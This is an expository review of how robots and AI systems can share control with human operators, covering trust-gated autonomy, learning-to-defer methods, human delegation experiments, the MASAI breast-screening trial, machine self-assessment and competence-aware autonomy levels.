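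Three meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, compare the influence of the person, the machine and the setting. Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, covered robots. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) extended the work to automation in general. Yu (2025), in *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, combined 120 studies of AI. Their average correlations with trust were:

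| Meta-analysis | Person | Machine | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hancock and colleagues | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* | 0.16 | 0.41 | too few studies |
| Yu | 0.25 (propensity) | 0.24 (performance) | 0.57 (social influence), 0.03 (task risk) |

The first two suggest that the machine matters much more than the person. But Hancock and colleagues warned that few studies had examined human characteristics, and their experimental estimate for those characteristics rests on only two studies. In the experiments that the 2016 meta-analysis combined, human and machine factors had almost equal effects, at 0.49 and 0.53 standard deviations. Yu's correlations for propensity and performance were also about equal, though the propensity correlation varied widely between studies.

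The findings on the setting raise a problem for basing a robot's autonomy on its operator's trust. Social influence was much more strongly linked to trust than the AI's performance was, so a robot might gain autonomy because its operator's colleagues like it. Task risk had almost no link to trust, so a robot controlled this way might be no more careful with a wine glass than with a plastic cup.

These correlations also depend on how much each factor varied in the studies. In an experiment that compares a good machine with a bad one, performance explains much of the difference in trust. In a warehouse where everyone uses the same model of robot arm, performance hardly varies between operators, so differences in trust must come mostly from other things, such as disposition, circumstances and which failures each operator has seen.

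### Propensity and actual use

Merritt and Ilgen found that extraversion and propensity to trust helped predict when people would use the automation, but other studies have not found that such traits predict use. Ranes and colleagues found that aviators with a higher propensity to trust reported more trust, but propensity didn't predict whether they turned the automation on, accepted prompts to use it or kept it running. The experiment was small, and raising the automation's reliability from 70% to 90% had no detectable effect on use either. *Can I get a second opinion?* reports that, in a medical screening task, users' traits also predicted their trust in the automation but not their use of it. Both results fit the weak link between trust and reliance.

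A study of locus of control found a similar gap. Locus of control is how much people believe events in their lives depend on their own actions, rather than on luck or other people. In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021) had 20 people take a simulated rescue robot to a victim and back. They could steer it themselves or let it navigate. For ten of them, only the operator could switch between these modes, while the other ten used a mixed-initiative system, in which the robot could switch too.

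When only the operator could switch control, people with a stronger belief in their own control over events (a more internal locus of control) trusted the robot less, with a correlation of −0.67. The correlation was not significant in the mixed-initiative group. Locus of control was not significantly related to how long people let the robot navigate in either group, which averaged 80% of the time without mixed initiative and 77% with it. A robot that took control according to the operator's trust might therefore have taken less control with some operators who were quite willing to let it drive.

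With only ten people in each group, the correlation of −0.67 is imprecise: the true relationship could be anywhere from very weak to very strong, and the difference between the groups could be chance. Every participant had an average or strong belief in their own control, so the experiment provides no evidence about people who think luck or others decide what happens to them.

### Two operators and one arm

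Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, measured how trust changed in 130 people as they used an automated threat detector. The detector was right 62% to 70% of the time. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials, and Chung and Yang fitted a formula to each person's ratings:

trust = (a + s × g) / (a + s × g + b + f × h)

Here s and f are the numbers of successes and failures so far. The values a and b represent the person's initial attitude, g is the weight they give to a success, and h is the weight they give to a failure. Trust runs from 0 to 1.

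The participants fell into three groups. Ninety-one were "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust was fairly high and followed the formula closely. Another 25 were "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low. The remaining 14 were "oscillators", whose trust swung widely.

Suppose Ana and Ben are equally skilled, but Ana has the average values for a Bayesian decision maker and Ben has those for a disbeliever. After both have seen a detector succeed 66 times and fail 34 times, Ana's trust has risen from 0.64 to 0.66, and Ben's has fallen from 0.18 to 0.15. They then work with identical robot arms that request approval before a lift whenever the operator's trust is below 0.5. If they trust the arms as they trusted the detector, Ana's arm won't request approval and Ben's will request it before every lift, though nothing about the work justifies the difference.

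More experience might not close the gap between Ana and Ben. With an arm that succeeds 90% of the time, the formula gives Ana a long-run trust of 0.91 and Ben only 0.37, because Ben gives a failure 15 times as much weight as a success. The arm would have to succeed about 94% of the time for his trust to settle above 0.5. These figures are extrapolated from a much less reliable detector, so they are only illustrative.

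This makes a trust-gated robot hard to certify as safe. Suppose each arm would fail on 100 of every 1,000 lifts, and an operator who has to approve every lift prevents half of the failures. Ana's arm then breaks 100 glasses and Ben's breaks 50. A manufacturer that tested the arm with people like Ben would underestimate the breakage with people like Ana by half. The breakage rate could also change when a warehouse hired new staff, even if the robot stayed the same. Operators differ in how carefully they check under any rule, but a fixed rule at least makes the robot divide control the same way with all of them.

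A trust gate also treats workers unequally. Ben has to approve every lift, so he probably finishes fewer of them, and if his employer pays or ranks people by output, he loses out because of his temperament. Checking more also put Chung and Yang's disbelievers at a disadvantage. They checked the detector's answer themselves in 78% of trials, compared with 51% for the Bayesian decision makers. They detected threats about equally well, but scored 19% lower on a second task they had to do at the same time. They could at least choose when to check, whereas a trust gate would make Ben approve even the lifts he would happily have let pass.

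The evidence on differences between groups of workers is weaker. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) lists studies in which trust in automation varied with culture, age, gender or personality, but describes this research as very limited. Yu found that the correlations of trust in AI with age and gender were, on average, close to zero. *Trusting the Machine* reports no significant gender difference in propensity to trust among 114 students.

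Yu's results for age depend on how researchers measured trust. Older people reported slightly less trust in AI (a correlation of −0.06) but behaved slightly more trustingly (0.13). A robot that asked operators about their trust might therefore do a little less for older workers, while one that inferred trust from behaviour might do a little more.

### Measuring change from a personal baseline

An obvious fix is to respond only to changes from each person's usual level of trust. Every robot would start with the same autonomy, gain some when its operator's trust rose above that level, and lose some when it fell below.

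Measuring trust as a change from each person's starting level would fix much of the problem. After the 100 trials with the detector, Ana's trust is 0.02 above where it started and Ben's is 0.02 below, so a gap of about 0.5 shrinks to 0.04. The correction also removes differences in how people use a rating scale. A sudden drop in trust could still signal to the system that an experienced operator had noticed something wrong.

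But people also differ in how quickly their trust changes. If an arm succeeds with 90 of its first 100 glasses, the formula raises Ana's trust by 0.10 and Ben's by 0.04, so Ana's arm gains more autonomy. Ben's trust also has little room to fall, and a rule that reduced autonomy after a drop of 0.2 could never take effect for someone who started at 0.18. A baseline would be of little use for the oscillators, since the formula's typical error was 0.24 for them, compared with 0.06 for the Bayesian decision makers.

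A baseline also requires a history of ratings. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) explains that early trust is vague and changes quickly before it stabilises. An operator's first few ratings are therefore a poor guide to their usual level. Chung and Yang had 100 ratings from each person. If the arm happens to break several glasses while the system is recording the baseline, the system treats unusually low trust as normal and then mistakes a return to ordinary performance for a reason to give the arm more autonomy.

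To save time, a designer might try to predict how a new operator's trust will change. Chung and Yang measured 28 personal characteristics and found that seven differed significantly between the groups, including neuroticism and the expectation that automated systems would improve performance. A decision tree based on these seven correctly classified 70% of a test sample. But 70% of all participants were Bayesian decision makers, so guessing that group for everyone would have been about as accurate, though it would have missed every disbeliever and oscillator. Scores on an ordinary propensity questionnaire did not differ significantly between the groups. Using a personality test to decide how much a worker's robot may do would also bring back the unfairness that the baseline was meant to remove.

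Even with a perfect baseline, the designer would need other evidence, such as the robot's success rate in tests, to decide how much autonomy it should have at the start. Operators' trust could stay steady whether a robot arm consistently succeeds 60% of the time or 99% of the time.

### When the difference is a preference

Some differences between operators deserve respect. Two equally skilled people could reasonably want different amounts of help from the same arm, because they may differ in how much risk they are willing to take or how much of the work they want to do themselves. In the earlier wine glass example, where stepping in cost 2 dollars' worth of attention, the arm should have handled only objects worth less than 25 dollars. For an operator who enjoys the work and puts that cost at 50 cents, the limit falls to 6.25 dollars.

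But trust is a poor measure of these preferences. Chung and Yang's three groups did not differ significantly in their willingness to take risks, but the disbelievers expected less benefit from automated systems, and after the experiment they were more confident in their own performance than the Bayesian decision makers. Those are beliefs about who does the job well, so a record of results can show that they are wrong, which it cannot do for a preference such as enjoying handling glasses.

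A single trust score mixes such beliefs with preferences, so it would be better to ask operators directly which objects they want to handle, especially if they have a right to choose. Even then, their preferences should count only for losses that are theirs to accept. If the glass belongs to a customer, replacing it costs the same whether or not the operator minds breaking it.

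## Sending each case to whoever is likelier to get it right

A designer can estimate how often the operator and the machine would each succeed at a given task, instead of asking how far the operator trusts the machine. A robot arm may handle plastic tumblers better than its operator does, but wet wine glasses worse. Routing sends each case to whichever of the two is more likely to succeed.

The rule is the expected-cost comparison, applied to one case at a time. Let x stand for everything the system can observe about a case, such as the shape of a glass or the pixels of an X-ray. The machine should take the case when

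p_H(x) − p_M(x) < w/c

As before, w is the cost of the human's time and c is the cost of an error, but the two probabilities of success now depend on the case.

Routing is worthwhile only if humans and machines fail on different cases, and there is evidence that they do. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which medical professionals and AI systems made systematically different errors. Combining human and AI diagnoses of the same case was more accurate than relying on either alone. Unlike routing, however, combining answers takes human time on every case.

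### Why a single trust score is too coarse

Suppose half the cases are easy and half are hard. The machine gets 95% of the easy ones right and 60% of the hard ones. The human gets 85% of each kind right, and for now we ignore how much of the human's time this takes.

| Who decides | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| Human alone | 85% | 85% | 85% |
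| Routing | 95% (machine) | 85% (human) | 90% |

An operator with perfectly calibrated overall trust would expect the machine to be right 77.5% of the time. Because the operator is right 85% of the time, they would do all the work themselves. That is the best anyone could do knowing only the two averages, but it leaves 15 errors in every hundred cases. Sending each case to whoever is likelier to get it right leaves 10 errors and halves the human's work. If a trust gate gave the machine a random 77.5% of the cases, overall accuracy would be only about 79%, below the 85% the human achieves alone.

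The averages are just as unhelpful when human time costs money. Say an error costs 50 dollars and the human's time costs 2 dollars a case. The expected cost per case is 0.15 × 50 + 2 = 9.50 dollars if the human does everything and 0.225 × 50 = 11.25 dollars if the machine does, so going by the averages, the human should do everything. If the human's time costs 5 dollars a case, the human's total rises to 12.50 dollars, and the machine should do everything, including the hard cases, which it gets wrong 40% of the time. Routing costs 6 dollars a case at the lower price and 7.50 dollars at the higher one.

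Trust with better resolution, at 0.95 on easy cases and 0.60 on hard ones, would solve this. But even at a coarser level, trust may have little to do with quality. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), a small study, found that people who began a work session more comfortable delegating to AI tended to be more confident in what they produced (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was not measurably more complete or valid.

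Routing also depends on recognising which cases are hard. If the system sorts each case correctly with probability q, its overall accuracy in the example is 0.725 + 0.175q. This is 90% with perfect sorting and 86.5% if the system sorts 80% of cases correctly. If it sorts fewer than about 71% correctly, it would be better to leave every case to the human.

### How a system learns to defer

Since the 1950s, engineers have studied classifiers that can decline to answer. In the usual approach, called rejection learning, the classifier hands over a case when its confidence is too low. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that this ignores who gets the case next. They describe a skin cancer detector that is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at recognising these, the detector should answer despite its uncertainty. It should also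 hand over fewer cases from a group of patients if the doctor is biased against that group.

Madras and colleagues called their alternative learning to defer. The model learns to predict an answer and a probability of passing the case to the human, and it passes when that probability is above 0.5. Its training loss for each case is its own loss if it answers and the human's loss if it passes. Rejection learning is the special case in which the human's loss is always the same.

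Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the method a firmer mathematical basis. The training data are triples, each made up of a case, the correct answer and the answer that a human gave. In radiology, a triple might be an X-ray, the confirmed diagnosis and a radiologist's reading. The aim is to minimise the average of

(1 − r(x)) × [machine wrong] + r(x) × [human wrong]

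where r(x) is 1 if the system defers to the human and 0 if it answers. Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. A designer can add a charge to the second term for the human's time, which plays the role of w/c.

This loss jumps between 0 and 1, so the usual training methods, which need a loss that changes smoothly, can't minimise it directly. Mozannar and Sontag therefore treat "defer" as one more possible answer. A model that chooses among ten diagnoses gets eleven outputs, which a softmax function turns into positive shares that add up to 1. The training loss for each case becomes

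−log q(correct answer) − [human right] × log q(defer)

where q is the share that the model gives to an output. The first term pushes the model towards the correct answer. The second pushes it towards deferring, but only on cases that the human got right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the shares settle at

q(answer i) = P(i is correct) / (1 + p_H(x))

q(defer) = p_H(x) / (1 + p_H(x))

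The model picks the option with the largest share, so it defers when p_H(x) exceeds p_M(x), the probability that its own best answer is correct. For a hard case in the earlier example, the machine's best answer has a share of 0.60/1.85 = 0.32 and deferring has 0.85/1.85 = 0.46, so the case goes to the human. For an easy case, the best answer has a share of 0.95/1.85 = 0.51, so the machine keeps the case.

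A simpler method is to train one model to do the task and another to predict when the human will be right, then compare their confidence. Mozannar and Sontag show why training both parts together can work better. Suppose a human diagnoses one group of patients perfectly, and a small model can't learn to diagnose everyone. The model should be trained to focus on the other patients. If it is trained without information about the human, it is fitted to both groups and may fit neither. This advantage should matter less for large models with plenty of data.

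These early methods assume a human whose accuracy doesn't change and whose time has a known price. Recent work relaxes both assumptions. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), several experts may charge different fees, and asking one is worthwhile only if it should reduce the loss by more than the fee. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a language model backed by a limited number of human experts. The penalty for deferring depends on how busy the experts are, and the system learns its rule during use from delayed feedback. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) lets p_H(x) change over time, because people tire and recover.

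### People delegate badly, even when they want to

The person could also do the routing by handing over the cases they expect to get wrong. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) compared handing over cases in each direction in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*. They asked 449 online workers to label 100 photographs, with ten possible labels for each. An image classifier working alone labelled 77% correctly, and people working alone 71.7%. People who could hand any photograph to the classifier reached 74.0%, which was not significantly better than people alone and was worse than the classifier alone. When the classifier handed photographs to people instead, accuracy was 87.0%. Perfect routing would have reached 89.9%.

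The classifier handed over a photograph whenever its estimated chance of being right was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone. So it used a separate estimate of p_M(x) for each photograph but only one number for p_H. Its estimates were accurate on average, which must have helped. They implied a score of 76.9%, almost exactly what the classifier achieved.

Fügener and colleagues calculated the 87.0% afterwards, by combining the classifier's answers with those of 146 people who had each labelled all 100 photographs. Nobody in the experiment was given only the photographs that the classifier had found difficult. Still, only three of the 146 combinations did worse than the classifier alone.

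A second experiment, with 453 people, examined why people delegated badly. Participants rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. Some were also advised to hand over every photograph unless their certainty was 4. They followed this advice quite closely, handing over 34% of the photographs, compared with 13% without the advice. But their accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7%, which was not statistically significant. When the strategy was enforced automatically, accuracy rose to 77.5%.

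Unwillingness to use the AI therefore can't explain much of the problem. People misjudged which photographs they would get wrong. Their certainty matched difficulty on the easier photographs but was unrelated to it on those that fewer than 70% of people could label. They all knew the classifier's overall accuracy, so even an operator with well-calibrated trust may delegate badly because they don't know where their own judgment fails. More information may help, since Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, found that teams did better when people had contextual information to guide their delegation.

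In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) trained one model to label distorted photographs and another to predict whether people would label each one correctly, using answers from 145 earlier workers. The system delegated a photograph to a person when the second model was more confident than the first. The 196 participants each labelled 20 photographs. Some received delegated photographs and knew it, some received them without being told, and the rest received a random selection.

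People who knew that the AI had delegated photographs to them labelled 84.5% of those photographs correctly, while the AI would have labelled 60% of them correctly. The team's calculated accuracy was 80.0%, compared with 75.8% for the AI alone and 67.1% for people alone. These figures imply that the AI delegated only about 17% of the photographs, and that the team's whole improvement over the AI came from people labelling that small share.

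Participants were also more satisfied with the delegated work, rating their satisfaction at 3.65 out of 5, compared with 3.35 for people who received a random selection. Knowing about the delegation made no significant difference. Hemmer and colleagues attribute the higher satisfaction to participants' greater confidence in their own ability. In other words, people enjoyed getting photographs they could label. The study took about ten minutes, so it doesn't show how satisfied they would be after a year of such work.

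### When the human has the last word

Most systems that combine people and AI show the person the AI's answer and let the person decide, rather than routing each case to one or the other. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments, more than 95% of which worked roughly this way. It expressed differences in units of standard deviation, using Hedges' g.

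On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54).

Cabrera and colleagues used the same procedure for three tasks, two of which illustrate the pattern. In recognising birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to rely on the AI. The photograph experiments fit this explanation, because people knew least about their own ability on the photographs that were hardest for them.

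These 106 experiments are probably the largest body of evidence on what happens when people judge for themselves whether to use a machine's answer or their own. They offer much less evidence on routing, because only three assigned parts of the work to the human and the AI in advance. The average result of those three was positive (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so they don't show whether routing helps.

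The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same studies and found that only 10 of 74 gave participants the correct answers as they went along. The typical study had 30 trials. In studies where the AI explained its answers, human–AI combinations tended to beat the better of the two working alone when people also received feedback (g = 0.30) and clearly fell short when they didn't (g = −0.31).

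None of those studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them could explain the gap. Fügener and colleagues assigned it at random in a further experiment with 289 people, who could delegate photographs to the classifier. Accuracy was 54.4% with feedback and 53.4% without it, and people delegated equally often. The classifier gave no explanations, so feedback might still help people who can also see why an AI reached its answer.

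### Allocating radiologists' time in the MASAI trial

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where AI has been tested in randomised trials. One of these trials, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), took place within Sweden's national screening programme.

In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, mammograms with low or intermediate scores went to one radiologist, and those with high scores went to two. A radiologist therefore still read every mammogram. Lund University explains that the software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

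About 90% of mammograms in the AI group went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2% and that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, without a significant increase in false alarms.

Finding more cancers is not always better, because some would never have caused harm. The latest results, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), therefore concern interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. The trial randomised 105,934 women and found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group (HealthDay,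 2026). It aimed to show that the AI-supported method was not worse, and it did. The 12% reduction in interval cancers was not statistically significant, as an expert panel notes in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, but screening with AI detected a significantly larger share of cancers.

This is strong evidence that software can direct scarce human time to particular cases without making care worse. The risk score estimates how likely a woman is to have cancer, which helps identify the mammograms that are worth the time of a second reading. It does not estimate whether the software or the radiologist would read her mammogram better, so this is not a test of full routing. Fewer readings alone should not reveal more cancers, so the triage probably explains most of the saved work, and the marks and scores that radiologists saw probably explain most of the extra cancers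 found.

Full routing would let the software clear some mammograms alone. Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, offers some evidence that this could work. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI reading alone in that trial found 0.98 times as many cancers as the standard two radiologists (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04).

### Too little data about each human

A router needs an estimate of the human's accuracy, but individual records are often short, and a new employee has none. If a radiologist is right 85% of the time, it takes about 200 cases with confirmed diagnoses to estimate that figure to within five percentage points. Separate estimates for ten kinds of case would take about 2,000.

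One solution is to pool data from many people, which Madras and colleagues recommended because people tend to make similar mistakes. Hemmer and colleagues' experiment supports this, since their model learned from earlier workers and still chose suitable photographs for new workers. But a pooled estimate will be wrong for anyone with unusual strengths. Mou and colleagues describe a method by Tailor and colleagues that learns from a population of experts how to adapt to someone new. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) instead uses active learning, in which the system chooses the most informative cases for the human to label.

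### Cases and people that change

The estimates can also become outdated when the work changes. Fügener and colleagues tested this by reducing the resolution of their photographs. The classifier's accuracy fell from 77% to 54%, while people working alone scored 48.1%. Having the classifier pass the photographs it was unsure about to people still raised accuracy to about 63% with the best confidence threshold, and nearly every threshold did better than either the classifier or people alone. This worked because the classifier still tended to be less confident when it was wrong. A classifier that was confident in its wrong answers on unfamiliar cases would not pass those cases to people.

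*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) presents a method for updating a router's deferral rule during use, even if the available experts change. In a test with human-labelled images, the experts it consulted were more accurate than those a comparison method consulted.

Human accuracy can change within a few hours. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Their method gives the router the human's recent record of right and wrong answers. In tests on images, using simulated humans whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators, the method was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than a router that ignored time. When they replayed the annotators' real answers, the gains were similar, though the smallest could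 have been due to chance.

Most of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern of a session. Removing the feedback about recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points, although the feedback mattered more when a simulated human departed from their usual pattern. Mou and colleagues also point out that the router receives the human's answers only on the cases it defers, so if it rarely defers to someone who is tired, it can't detect when they have recovered. The grocery robot's trust estimates had the same weakness.

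### Leaving people the hard cases

In the earlier example, the human got 85% of the hard cases right while doing a mixture of easy and hard ones. Their accuracy could fall if every case were hard. Routing would still be better than having the human do everything as long as the human got more than 75% of the hard cases right, since 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.85.

Fügener and colleagues suggest that people might prefer this arrangement because easy photographs are boring and hard ones are a challenge. Hemmer and colleagues did measure greater satisfaction, but their system gave people photographs they were good at classifying. A system that hands over every case it is likely to get wrong may give people many cases that nobody can solve. Designers can reduce this problem by estimating p_H(x) for each case instead of using an average.

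Routing can also take into account what people like doing. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, asked 800 people to act as managers and assign projects to a human or an AI. Participants were willing to give up some accuracy to spare a worker an unpleasant task or leave them an enjoyable one. In the first experiment, which didn't specify the stakes, a 10-point gap in accuracy counted for about as much as 35 points of enjoyment, on a scale up to 100. In the second, it counted for about 30 points when the stakes were low and 61 when they were high. A router could reflect this by setting a lower w for work that the human enjoys.

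### Keeping skills and estimates up to date

People may also lose skills they stop using. If the machine takes all the easy cases for years, the human may be worse at them when the machine breaks down. None of the photograph experiments could detect such a loss, because they lasted about an hour or less. MASAI's design offers some protection, since radiologists still read every mammogram, though with the software's help.

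A simple precaution is to give the human a random sample of the cases the machine would normally keep. In the example, sending them 10% of the easy cases would lower overall accuracy from 90% to 89.5% and take up some of their time. It would also show whether their accuracy had changed, which partly removes the blind spot that Mou and colleagues describe. Nobody can say in general whether 10% of the easy cases is enough to maintain a skill, since a surgeon presumably needs more practice than someone labelling photographs.

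Estimates of the machine's ability can go out of date even faster. Suppose an update raises the machine's accuracy on hard cases from 60% to 90%, but the router still uses the old figure. It keeps sending the hard cases to the human, and overall accuracy stays at 90%, although the updated machine would reach 92.5% handling every case alone. For the same reason, the older experiments are a poor guide to who is better today. Those in the meta-analysis appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, and Fügener and colleagues used an image classifier from 2016.

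p_M is much easier to update than p_H. A company can run each new version of the machine on a stored set of cases with known answers before releasing it, without asking any human to repeat the work. It should check each kind of case separately, because an update can improve average accuracy while making some kinds worse. Updating is easier if the company models the machine's and the human's accuracy separately, because it then only has to replace the machine's accuracy model. A jointly trained system may need retraining as a whole.

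If the new version does better than the human on every kind of case, the routing rule will send the human only the random sample. That sample then matters more, because it is the only source of new evidence about whether the human would still do worse.

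## Letting the machine judge its own competence

A company can test a robot arm on thousands of glasses and still not know how well the arm will handle the next one, which may be wet or half hidden behind a jug. With self-assessment, the machine estimates its own chance of success at the specific task, p_M(x) in the routing rule, and requests help or hands over control when that chance is low.

The arm could simulate the lift many times and count how often the glass survives. It could check that the conditions its designers assumed still hold, such as good lighting and a working grip sensor. It could also look up how similar lifts went. If a neural network chooses the grip, the arm could use the network's confidence in its choice. These methods estimate only the machine's chances of success, so deciding who should control the lift still requires a separate estimate of the operator's.

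### Simulating the plan

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. Its running example is a self-driving truck that delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to steal them. The framework rates five things: how well the truck's goals match the user's, how accurate its model of the world is, how good its planner is, how the trip is likely to turn out, and how similar trips went in the past. The paper gives detailed calculations for the planner's quality and the likely outcome.

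To assess the outcome, the truck first makes a plan using its model of the roads and the gang. It then simulates the trip many times, with chance events varying from run to run. The user has set a minimum acceptable result, such as arriving within 60 minutes, and the software measures how far each simulated trip beats or misses it. In its simplest form, the score is

score = (U − L) / (U + L)

U is the average margin by which trips beat the standard, counting trips that miss it as zero. L is the average shortfall, counting trips that meet it as zero. The score runs from −1 to 1, and the truck can report it in words, from "very bad" to "very good" confidence.

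Suppose 80 of 100 simulated trips arrive 10 minutes early and 20 arrive 30 minutes late. U is 0.8 × 10 = 8, L is 0.2 × 30 = 6, and the score is 2/14, or 0.14, which counts as "fair". If the late trips were 2 minutes late instead, L would be 0.4 and the score 0.90, or "very good". The truck is on time in 80% of trips in both cases. Because the score combines the chance of failure with its size, it is informative for a supervisor but can't replace p_M in the expected-cost comparison. For that comparison, the designer can use the share of simulated trips that succeed.

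Israelsen and colleagues summarise an experiment in which 255 online participants decided whether to approve or cancel each delivery. Those who saw reports on both the likely outcome and the planner's quality completed more deliveries on average than the other groups and trusted the truck slightly more.

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, let people divide control more finely. Their 155 online participants guided a simulated robot across a grid and could switch between driving it themselves and letting it drive. Falling into a crater ended the task, and debris could knock the robot off course when it was driving itself. The robot had simulated each layout 100 times, and on some tasks it reported its confidence before setting off. For some participants, the researchers replaced these reports with random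 ones.

Teams failed significantly less often with genuine reports than with no reports. People also abandoned more tasks when they saw a report, which may explain some of the improvement. The results are less certain than the published statistics suggest, because the analysis treated about 1,240 tasks as independent observations although each person did about eight.

Participants did more of the driving when the robot reported low confidence than when it reported high confidence. Genuine reports did not significantly raise their trust, but trust was about one standard deviation higher when the robot followed its plan throughout than when it chose about half its moves at random. People could therefore divide control according to the reports without trusting the robot much more or less overall. The trust questionnaire covered a group of tasks, so it couldn't have shown which layout was dangerous.

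However, people tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate, so a robot that judges its own competence poorly could lead its operator to hand over control at the wrong times.

A forecast made before the task can also go out of date. In a disaster zone, for example, debris may fall across the route after the robot sets off. Repeating all the simulations every few seconds would take a lot of computing power, so in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) have the robot repeat them only when something surprising happens. Their surprise index is the total probability of all the events that the robot considered less likely than the one it observed, so a lower index means a greater surprise. Suppose the robot predicted a 70% chance of being at point A after a minute, 25% at B and 5% at C. If it finds itself at B, the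 index is 5%, which would trigger new simulations if the designer had set the threshold at 10%. The new forecast may be better than the old one, in which case the operator can give the robot more autonomy.

### Checking assumptions against past experience

Another method checks, without simulation, whether the robot's software is working under the conditions it was built for. In *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023), designers list the assumptions behind the robot's decision-making algorithms and write a small checker program for each one. A mapping program, for example, might rely on sensor readings varying little and stationary objects staying in the same place on the map. Other checkers measure progress on the task. The robot turns the results into a list of numbers, finds past runs with similar lists, and uses those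 runs to adjust a performance estimate made for normal conditions.

Cao and colleagues found that this predicted performance accurately for two simulated robots navigating and a real one arranging blocks on a table. It also worked when they changed the environment or the hardware partway through a task. But designers have to write the checkers, which takes time they could have spent improving the robot's performance.

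Israelsen and colleagues object that a sophisticated robot may depend on too many assumptions for anyone to list. A broken assumption also doesn't always mean failure. The truck might still arrive if its map is wrong about a road it never uses. The comparison with past runs partly addresses this second point, because it can show which broken assumptions have affected performance, but it doesn't help with an assumption that nobody thought to check.

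### Learning from approvals and overrides

A robot can also learn how much autonomy to use from the way people respond to it. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020) introduced a planning method for this. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, describe a version with four levels:

| Level | What the human does | Feedback the robot can receive |
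|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Carries out the action | None |
| Verified autonomy | Approves or refuses the action beforehand | Approval or refusal |
| Supervised autonomy | Watches and can take over | Override or no signal |
| Unsupervised autonomy | Nothing | None |

The robot estimates the probability of each kind of feedback for each action in each situation. If people have approved 18 of its 20 requests to open a certain kind of door, it might estimate a 90% chance of approval next time. It also has a model of what happens when it acts and another of what happens when the human takes over. Under supervision, for example, it predicts the result by combining the two:

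P(no override) × result if the robot acts + P(override) × result if the human acts

The robot then chooses the action and autonomy level with the lowest expected total cost, which includes the human's time. It can use only the levels permitted for that action and needs the human's permission before trying a new one. A delivery robot might therefore have to ask before every road crossing until someone allows it to cross under supervision.

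Informally, the robot's competence is the highest level it can handle without people overriding it. Formally, it is the level with the lowest expected cost, given perfect knowledge of how the human would respond. The 2020 paper that introduced the method proves that the robot eventually operates at this level everywhere, provided that the human's responses follow fixed probabilities, the robot keeps receiving feedback in every relevant situation, and the human is willing to permit the best level. The first assumption is a strong one, because real operators get tired and change their minds.

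In the same paper, Basich and colleagues tested the method on a simulated delivery robot and a simulated self-driving car, and found that learning the right level from experience helped in both. But they point out that the convergence result doesn't show how high that level will be. A robot that can't detect what the human is responding to may settle permanently at a low level.

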